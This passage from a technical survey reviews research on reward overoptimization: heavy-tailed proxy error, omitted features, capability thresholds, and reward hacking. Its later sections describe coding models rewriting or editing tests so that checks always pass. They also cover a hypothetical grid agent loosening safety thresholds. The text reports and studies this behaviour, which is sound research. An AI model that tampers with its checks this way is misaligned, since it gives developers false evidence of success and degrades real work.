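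For example, suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then k is 0.8, and choosing the response with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000 raises the proxy reward by 3.6 points on average and the true reward by 2.9. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead, k is only 0.1, and the proxy reward rises by 10.2 points on average while the true reward rises by 1.0.

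Since k stays the same however strong the optimization, more noise makes the true reward lag further behind but never makes it fall.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. For example, error could follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. One response in 1,000 would then have an error above 10, and one in a million above 100. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, it would exceed 10 in only about one in 10²³ responses.

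*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous error in its proxy reward.

The Pareto example shows how this works. Choose a threshold t, and raise the probability of an error above t from q = 1/t³ to some larger p. Errors above t average 1.5t, so the proxy reward rises by about 1.5pt. The KL divergence is

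p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 1/√t, the results are:

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t, before | Share after | Proxy gain | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

The proxy gain grows without limit while KL shrinks toward zero. If the error is independent of the true reward, the true reward doesn't change. Even if the two are related, the square-root ceiling on gains still applies to a light-tailed true reward, and it limits the change in the last row to less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

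Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though it means the policy ends up no better than it started, not that it becomes harmful. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. The researchers think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both proxy reward and KL, which could still improve the true reward. They see more danger when developers hold KL near a fixed target. The target limits how much quality can improve but not how extreme a rare error can become, so larger errors eventually raise the proxy reward more than better answers do.

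They produced the effect using PPO with a KL target of 0.5 nats. The proxy reward was the score of a reward model, which stood in for the true reward, plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared. Midway through training, the 1-billion-parameter policy wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Limiting the size of rewards, as some developers do, would have prevented this.

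Heavy-tailed error also undermines best-of-n, but gradually. A very high score then usually comes from one huge error and gives almost no information about quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the average true reward of responses above a score threshold returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

In simulations with up to 65,536 samples, the true reward rose steadily when the error was normally distributed. In five of six combinations with heavy-tailed error (lognormal or Student-t), it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined. Pure noise can therefore produce the familiar rise and fall, as long as extreme errors are common enough.

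### Light-tailed error and independence

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. The printed theorem leaves out the independence condition, but the paper's discussion section includes it.

The reweighting formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why independence matters. That policy gives each response a weight of e^(λ(V + Z)), which is e^(λV) × e^(λZ). If V and Z are independent, the factor for Z cancels when averaging V:

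E_λ[V] = E₀[V·e^(λV)] / E₀[e^(λV)]

This is the average the policy would reach if it optimized the true reward directly with the same λ. It always rises with λ. The calculation needs finite averages, which normal tails guarantee but exponential ones don't.

Without independence, even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all others correctly. Most very high scores then belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors. The average true reward is 0.74 among responses that score at least 1, but only 0.34 among those that score at least 3. At extreme scores, the average approaches 1 rather than growing without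 limit. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as zero. The limit is 1 because better responses within the mediocre range need smaller errors to reach the same score.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline in the 2022 experiments to this kind of dependence, since reward models appeared light-tailed in their own tests. Optimizing for high error may also bring out features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models may still have had heavy-tailed errors.

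### Tests of two reward models

The team tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

These tests measured the tail of the proxy reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. They also couldn't rule out exploits too rare to appear in the samples.

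The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs with an algorithm that uses the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. The best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, or about −10 per token. A policy that used this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

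0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats

and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. (The paper prints 0.026, but its own figures multiply to 0.019.) For the same KL, best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million responses and gain around five standard deviations if rewards were normal.

Such an exploit doesn't help an optimizer that has to stay close to its starting policy. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, always using the input would increase reward after the KL penalty only if the input's lead in reward exceeded about 13 points, and its actual lead was 1.9. This supports the view that gibberish exploits of this kind are manageable. But the algorithm searched for high reward without regard to KL, so the test doesn't show whether exploits in fluent prose exist. Fluent exploits would require far less KL divergence. The amount required also depends on the starting policy, since a model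 that already tends to write an exploit needs to change little to write it more often.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

High proxy reward may come with low true reward because the two compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, several features that a person values, and a proxy that includes only some of those features. An optimizer increases proxy reward by taking resources from the features the proxy omits.

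Their example is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of content and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The starting point and path in the following table are invented.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
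|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true reward rises and then falls smoothly, but the fall becomes steeper near the end. True reward drops by almost 1.9 points as proxy reward rises by its last 0.14 points.

In this example, the loss stops growing when the omitted features reach zero. If those features can keep falling, the loss may have no limit. Suppose two features, a and b, must sum to zero, and the true reward is −e^(−a) − e^(−b). Optimizing a proxy that counts only a lowers the true reward from −2 at a = 0 to −20 at a = 3 and −148 at a = 5. Each further point of proxy reward multiplies the loss by about 2.7. The curve is smooth, but the true reward falls without limit.

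Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will push the true reward below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, every sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if each feature adds less and less value per unit of resources as it grows.

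They propose either holding the omitted features constant or repeatedly updating the proxy. Updating guarantees improvement if people always choose the features that currently matter most per unit of resources, and if the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. This supports the argument that relabelling can keep up with optimization, but it requires that people notice which features are becoming scarce and that the optimizer doesn't interfere with the updates.

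### Walls in the space of policies

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the decline geometrically for agents that act over many steps in a finite environment. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty compares these same frequencies. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and a policy's average reward is a linear function of the frequencies. Each reward therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest.

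An optimizer starts with a policy inside the solid and moves it in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise. When the policy reaches a wall, it slides along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy reward, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the proxy points 60° away from the true reward and both directions have length 1. The policy moves two units in the proxy direction before it reaches a wall, which raises the proxy reward by 2 and the true reward by 1. If the wall runs at 60° to the proxy and 120° to the true reward, sliding three units along it adds another 1.5 to the proxy reward but subtracts 1.5 from the true reward, leaving the true reward 0.5 below its starting value.

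The true reward switches abruptly from rising to falling at the wall, then declines steadily along it. A small change in the proxy can also have a large effect if it changes which way the policy slides, because full optimization then ends at a different corner of the solid.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward declined in simulated grids, trees and random environments. They mixed pairs of random rewards to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward fell after a peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and falls were less common when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail.

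They also derived a stopping rule for a developer who knows the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The developer stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, the gain per unit is 1 before the wall and 0.5 along it. Since sin 60° is 0.87, the developer stops at the wall. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was below 30° would continue and lose the gain.

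The rule prevented a decline in every simulated case, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the true reward in the example lay 60° from the proxy on the other side, it would point directly along the wall, and stopping would lose three points.

### A fixed objective and a highly capable agent

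Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a highly capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a proxy that depends only on outcomes, not on how it brings them about. They imagine a coding agent for a power grid, with a proxy that penalizes outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a serious blackout more likely.

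Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two imaginary agents. One is untrained and acts without knowing anything about the environment or people's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless. The other is highly capable but maximizes an objective unrelated to human wishes, and they expect the resulting world to have almost no value. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a safety threshold set between the rewards of these two agents. The threshold can be as high as the untrained agent's reward, so even performance only slightly worse than the untrained agent's can count as catastrophic.

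Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's wishes that a safe proxy must contain. In a simple version, each outcome is either acceptable or not, a share p of outcomes is acceptable, and each outcome is attainable with probability a. To reach an acceptable outcome with probability v, the proxy needs at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))] bits

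The bracket is roughly the amount of information needed to identify one acceptable outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can attain, so the proxy has to identify about 1/a acceptable outcomes before it is likely to include one the agent can attain. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that each outcome takes terabytes to identify and that the proxy would have to identify millions or billions of them.

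That estimate depends on acceptable outcomes being extremely rare. If one outcome in a trillion is acceptable, one in a billion is attainable, and v is 0.9, the formula gives about 35 billion bits. That is far more than people could supply one comparison at a time, but it is only 4.4 gigabytes. If existing human writing can supply much of the information, it may be possible to meet the requirement.

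The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. Reward models do generalize to new responses, although imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, where *a* becomes the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given group. They argue that *a* remains tiny, but their argument depends on assuming that all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. If a group is as broad as "the grid keeps running normally", an agent can almost always reach some outcome in it, and the bound shrinks to a few dozen bits.

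Two further assumptions are that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable and that the designer never updates the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating as a remedy but leave its analysis to future work. They also note that developers usually freeze a model after training, and a frozen model may not be maximizing any objective.

The result on limited capability, called "Goldilocks' Law", assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and that the best untrained policies sometimes differ in true value. Then for any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy and some amount of optimization beat the untrained baseline. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus normal noise. At zero optimization, the slope of the true reward is η times the average variance in true value among the best untrained policies, which is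 positive. So a little optimization helps, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or the right amount of optimization, or show that a developer's own proxy would help.

Full optimization can be disastrous in this setting even though the proof's noise is normal and independent of the true reward. An invented example shows why the reassuring calculation for normal error no longer applies. Suppose 99% of untrained policies lead to one ordinary outcome with a true reward of 1, and the other 1% are spread evenly over a billion strange outcomes with a true reward of 0. The proxy scores the ordinary outcome correctly but adds an independent normal error, with a standard deviation of 1, to the score of each strange outcome. The table shows the effect of reweighting policies by e^(λ × proxy reward).

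| λ | Share of strange outcomes | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.994 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.990 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 5 | over 90% | below 0.1 |

No single strange outcome is likely to have a large error, but there are so many that the largest error among them is about 6, and a strong optimizer finds the outcome that has it. The ordinary outcome has only one chance at a large error, however many policies lead to it. Light optimization helps slightly, and then most of the value disappears between λ = 3 and λ = 5. Over the same range, KL rises from about 0.2 to about 15 nats, so a plot against KL would still show a gradual decline.

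### What a developer could measure beforehand

The property that determines how much the true reward can fall is different in each model.

| Model | What separates gradual from catastrophic loss | Can a developer measure it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal error | Nothing, since there is no decline. The ratio of variances sets the lag | Yes, from responses with trusted scores, if the assumptions hold beyond the sample |
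| Independent heavy-tailed error | How slowly extreme errors become rare | Partly. Sampling misses rare errors, and a search can find exploits but not rule them out |
| Omitted features | How far those features can fall, and how much harm their scarcity does | Only if the developer knows what the proxy omits |
| Walls in policy space | The angle between the rewards, and the direction of the walls | The angle, with trusted scores. The walls only in small environments |
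| Fixed objective, capable agent | How rare acceptable outcomes are, and how many outcomes the agent can reach | Not at present, because most of these outcomes have never occurred |

Trusted scores for a sample of the starting policy's responses can therefore help a developer forecast an early, gradual decline. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of catastrophe, which depends on responses and outcomes the starting policy almost never produces.

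## Do more capable optimizers make proxies fail suddenly?

Most overoptimization curves show what happens when a developer optimizes the same model harder. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when the developer switches to a more capable model, and found that the true reward sometimes dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of capability.

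### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy for each of four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, the Atari game River Raid and blood-glucose management. They trained agents on the proxies by reinforcement learning, then scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, others replaced a goal with a different measure of it, and one measured speed on only part of the road.

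"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) varied agents' capability through larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations. It defines a phase transition as a level of capability at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward falls sharply.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall with capability? | Phase transition? |
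|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
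| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Confuses health risk with cost of treatment | Yes | No |

More capable optimizers did not always lower the true reward when the proxy was flawed. The true reward didn't fall for four of the nine proxies, and it declined without a sudden drop for the glucose proxy.

### The car that stops on the ramp

In the clearest case, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway from a ramp, and simulated human drivers control most of the cars. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is higher when average speed is higher. Small networks learned to merge, but large networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, because merging slows the many cars already on the highway.

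An invented example shows how one reward can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose nine cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, so the average speed across all ten cars rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. But the tenth car never arrives, and if the simulation ends after 300 seconds and counts that as its commute, the average commute rises from 50 to 66 seconds.

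*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same exploit in a later version of the simulation, where a fleet of automated cars blocks the ramp so that other vehicles can't merge. The exploit therefore doesn't depend on one particular training run, but its reappearance doesn't show how suddenly it emerges as networks grow.

A developer who watched only the proxy might notice little when an agent switched from merging to stopping. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent with skill s earns a proxy reward of 10 + s by doing the task properly and 4 + 3s by using an exploit. The true reward is also 10 + s for doing the task, but only 2 for using the exploit. An agent that maximizes the proxy does the task until s = 3, where both strategies earn a proxy reward of 13. Just above that point, it switches to the exploit and its true reward falls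 from 13 to 2, while its proxy reward starts to rise faster without a jump.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a similar threshold exists for agents that can spend effort either on real work or on manipulating an evaluation. As capability grows, manipulation may start to yield more reward than work, even though the agent's objective stays the same.

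### Warning signs that failed

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were mostly positively correlated, even where agents exploited the proxy. This can happen on the highway because faster cars have shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, so the two rewards mostly rise and fall together. They diverge when a car blocks itself or others, which is rare in ordinary driving.

The team also tested whether a developer could detect harmful policies without the true reward. Each detector measured how differently an unknown policy and a trusted one chose their actions. Every baseline detector failed on at least one task, and the focus on actions is a likely reason. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused three of the simulations and found that, in the glucose one, comparing the situations that policies reached captured the harmful behaviour better than comparing their actions.

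### How strong is the evidence for a threshold?

Pan and colleagues marked the phase transitions on their plots but report no statistical test for them and no number of random seeds, so it is hard to tell whether a second set of runs would have put the transitions in the same places. The change on the highway is convincingly a change in kind, because stopping is a different behavior from merging, but the exact network size at which it happens is much less certain.

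In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tasks such as addition, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer sequences than those in the training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a plot with one run per size could show either a steady trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

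The same could happen with exploits. Suppose the chance that a training run finds an exploit is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing network sizes. A researcher who trains one agent at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean break, where every agent below some size behaves well and every agent above it uses the exploit. A developer who trains one large agent would still face a real danger, but no particular size would separate safe agents from unsafe ones.

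Zhao and colleagues also found some abrupt changes. Models with a single layer never handled the longer additions, and successful runs appeared suddenly at a minimum depth, well before most runs succeeded. So a network can be too small to learn a skill at all, and it may also be too small to learn an exploit.

Two differences from preference training also limit how far the experiments generalize. The agents were small networks trained for a single task, and people wrote the rewards by hand. A short formula for average speed has one large, consistent flaw that every sufficiently capable agent can find. A reward model learned from many comparisons may have many smaller flaws that an optimizer finds at different times, in which case average true reward would fall more gradually. People also write automatic checkers by hand, so the results may apply more directly to them.

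### Could the choice of metric create the drop?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps in the abilities of language models come from how researchers score them. They start with a model whose chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size. If the score counts only answers in which every token is correct, and errors are independent, a model with per-token accuracy p gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For answers of ten tokens:

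| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column changes steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model that is right 0.6% of the time will usually score zero on 50 questions.

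Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on the metric, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. As models grew, success appeared suddenly when the whole answer had to be correct, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong digits in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers add that some sudden abilities may still be real.

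Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and found that performance on two sets of exam questions began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the squared error of the probabilities. The two clusters in Zhao and colleagues' experiments also remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

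The objection has less force against Pan and colleagues' result. Commuting time is continuous, with no pass mark to make a small increase look like a large one. More importantly, the true reward is by definition what people want from the system, so a sharp fall in it is a real loss even if something else changes smoothly. For example, the chance that a network stops a car on the ramp might rise gradually with the network's size, but a driver who is stopped there still doesn't arrive.

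The objection does apply to forecasting. If a smoother quantity exists, a developer who measures it might see the fall coming. For example, the highway agents might brake a little longer on the ramp with each increase in model size before they stopped altogether. A developer who tracked braking times would then have a warning that they couldn't get from counting completed merges. The point about small test sets applies too. An exploit that an agent uses once in 1,000 trials will probably not appear in a test of 50, so its later appearance will look more sudden than it was.

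### Why both results can be true

The mathematics that makes an overoptimization curve smooth applies to a single starting policy, but Pan and colleagues' main plots compare separately trained agents, so neighbouring points on those plots need not be close together.

Training time differs from the other three measures of capability that Pan and colleagues use, because more training optimizes the same agent further. In the example they plot, the true reward first rises with training and then falls, much as it does in an overoptimization curve.

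Smooth curves and a sudden failure can coexist under best-of-n. Suppose five models of increasing capability write the same exploit at different rates, and the proxy always ranks the exploit first.

| Model | How often it writes the exploit | How often the exploit wins at n = 1,000 | n at which the exploit wins 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 105,000 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10,500 |
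| C | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,050 |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 105 |
| E | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 10 |

For any one model, the average gold reward changes smoothly with n. But if a developer finds that 1,000 samples are safe for model B and uses the same number for model D, most outputs will contain the exploit. A peak measured on one model is therefore not a safe limit for a more capable one. In this example, the developer could predict the failure because the safe number of samples shrinks tenfold with each model. To do so, they would have to measure how often each model writes the exploit, which requires knowing what the exploit is.

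Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly moved the peak, but they tested only two sizes. Wolf and colleagues later cited this finding as one reason for testing only a small policy in their retraining experiments.

### Language models of different sizes

Several studies in 2026 trained language models of different sizes against the same proxy, and their results point in opposite directions.

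In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with three planted weaknesses. One weakness let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but under 10% of a complete set.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their first reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Their second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. They used a much larger model to judge which responses were hacks.

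| Proxy | Share of hacks, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues: flawed tests | 8% (1.5 billion parameters), 48% (7 billion), 65% (14 billion) |
| Yao and colleagues: form and refusal | 43% (2 billion), 33% (4 billion), 19% (8 billion), 18% (32 billion) |
| Yao and colleagues: keywords added | 26% (2 billion), 17% (4 billion), 15% (8 billion), 12% (32 billion) |

Beigi and colleagues tested three model sizes, which are too few to establish the "threshold-like" pattern they describe. The first step in the table covers much more than a doubling, because the 7-billion-parameter model is nearly five times as large as the smallest. Per doubling, hacking rises by about 18 percentage points between the first two sizes and 17 between the last two, which is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale of model size. The definition of a hack also uses two cut-offs, which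 makes it the kind of metric that Schaeffer and colleagues warn about.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, larger models hacked less, but training on the flawed reward still made their responses worse. After training on the first reward, the largest model gave worse responses than before in 55% of comparisons. Hacks were also more common where training had raised its proxy reward than in its responses overall, so the training was reinforcing them.

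The difficulty of the exploit may explain why the two studies disagree. Even a small model can refuse every question, so greater size helps a model answer properly much more than it helps it exploit that reward. But a model has to know something about how a flawed test works to pass it without solving the problem, and a larger model is more likely to know this. Neither study varied the difficulty of the exploit, so this explanation remains a guess.

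The training algorithm also matters. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With the DAPO algorithm, hacking fell from 67% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter one. With RLOO, it stayed at 67–68%, and the share of harmless questions that the model handled worse than before rose from 80% to 86%. At the smallest size, RLOO also raised the proxy reward fastest, so a more effective optimizer of a bad reward can do more harm even with the same model.

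Raychev and colleagues come closest to the experiment that would settle the question. They followed four policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters throughout training against fixed AI judges. Their plots include early gains and late reversals, but each line comes from a single run, so differences between the sizes could be due to chance.

Comparisons of finished models are weaker evidence, because the models differ in much more than capability. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding models tend to have a smaller gap between visible and hidden test scores, though the gap is never zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because training, prompting and tasks also differ.

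In one training run, Beigi and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and later fell to 12%. Hacks didn't make up a sustained 25% of its programs until about step 164. Between those steps, the model wrote more programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. Someone with access to the complete tests would have seen the decline begin more than 60 steps before hacking became common.

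The researchers also found a warning sign that didn't depend on the complete tests. At each stage of training, they showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it and why. Saved copies of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but explained the hacks well hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later. Copies that already hacked 15–30% of the time but explained the hacks poorly reached only 25%. However, a developer needs examples of the exploits to build such a test, and Beigi and colleagues had them because they had planted the weaknesses themselves.

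## What happens when the optimizer can act on its own scorer?

In the experiments that produced smooth curves, the policy could not change the scorer. A coding agent, however, can write files, run programs and read the results, and its proxy reward is usually whether a set of tests passes. If the agent can read those tests, it can copy the expected answers into its program. If it can edit the tests, or the software that runs them, it can earn full reward without solving anything. Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, and tampering with the tools, logs and tests around the judge, which is the only level that requires an agent that can act.

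Tampering often takes several steps that raise the score only if the agent completes them all. The agent has to find the tests, work out what counts as a pass, change the right file and submit. A partly completed exploit adds nothing to the score, whereas each extra sentence of padding may raise a reward model's score a little. As with the hidden exploits under best-of-n, only the share of attempts that use the exploit can grow gradually.

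KL divergence from the starting policy is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose the starting policy tampers with the tests in a fraction q of its attempts. A policy that always tampers, in the same ways as before, has a KL divergence of log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats if q is 1%. The KL divergence would be the same for a harmless habit that was equally rare, such as signing each program with a joke, but a coding agent that always tampers may solve no problems.

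### Retreat and return

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

Training went through the same three phases in both models with all five random seeds. From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but their own programs failed the new tests. After about 10 steps they mostly stopped tampering and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

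The hacking rate therefore changed unevenly over training. Attempts to hack started high, fell, and then rose again, and successful hacks became dominant fairly abruptly, early in a run of 200 steps. A developer who inspected the models at step 20 might have concluded that they had stopped tampering without intervention.

Wu and Tang then compared these models with others trained without access to the tests. They measured hacking when the models had access to the tests and problem-solving when they didn't.

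| Model | Access to tests in training | Hacking rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

The return to hacking depended on how often honest solutions earned reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. In another test, which capped the number of correct programs that could count toward each update, hacking returned sooner when the cap was lower.

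The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), helps explain this. It compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose 16 programs compile and one of them hacks the tests. If the other 15 all fail, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight of the other 15 are correct, the hack's reward is only 0.9 standard deviations above the average, and each correct program gets the same credit. The same exploit gets about four times as much reinforcement on a problem that the model can't solve.

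Wu and Tang let the models rewrite their own tests so that hacking would be easy to observe. They don't claim that production systems usually allow this, and they note that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their own remedy, which changes the training signal.

### A few cheats in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. In each problem, the model has to reach a target by arithmetic, using every given number once. It receives one file with the problem and a blank for the answer, and another file with the check. It can edit both files, so it can change the target or make the check always succeed instead of solving the problem. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes after the model's edits. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. Calculating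 the true reward exactly avoids the main weakness of a gold reward model, which is that it may share the proxy's errors.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the same loophole was open to them.

The result changed when the researchers fine-tuned the resistant models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that were cheats, which o4-mini had produced unprompted when it couldn't find an answer. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but most began to do so within about 100 steps. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the hacking rate peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the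 final evaluation. The true reward collapsed as the proxy reward climbed, and some models abandoned correct methods they had been using. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Hacking rose quickly from near zero over the training steps, but the published curves are rolling averages, so they can't show whether any run jumped from one step to the next. Hacking increased more gradually with the share of cheats in the fine-tuning data. Khalifa and colleagues made sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats and tested them on three small models. All three started hacking earlier when the set contained more cheats. In Qwen2.5-3B, hacking levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share of cheats and at roughly 50% with the larger shares.

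These numbers also show that a takeover needs little KL. If a fine-tuned model started out cheating in 1.2% of attempts, the same rate as in its training data, reaching 96% would take at least 4.1 nats. Best-of-n reaches that KL with about 160 samples, well inside the range that Gao and colleagues measured.

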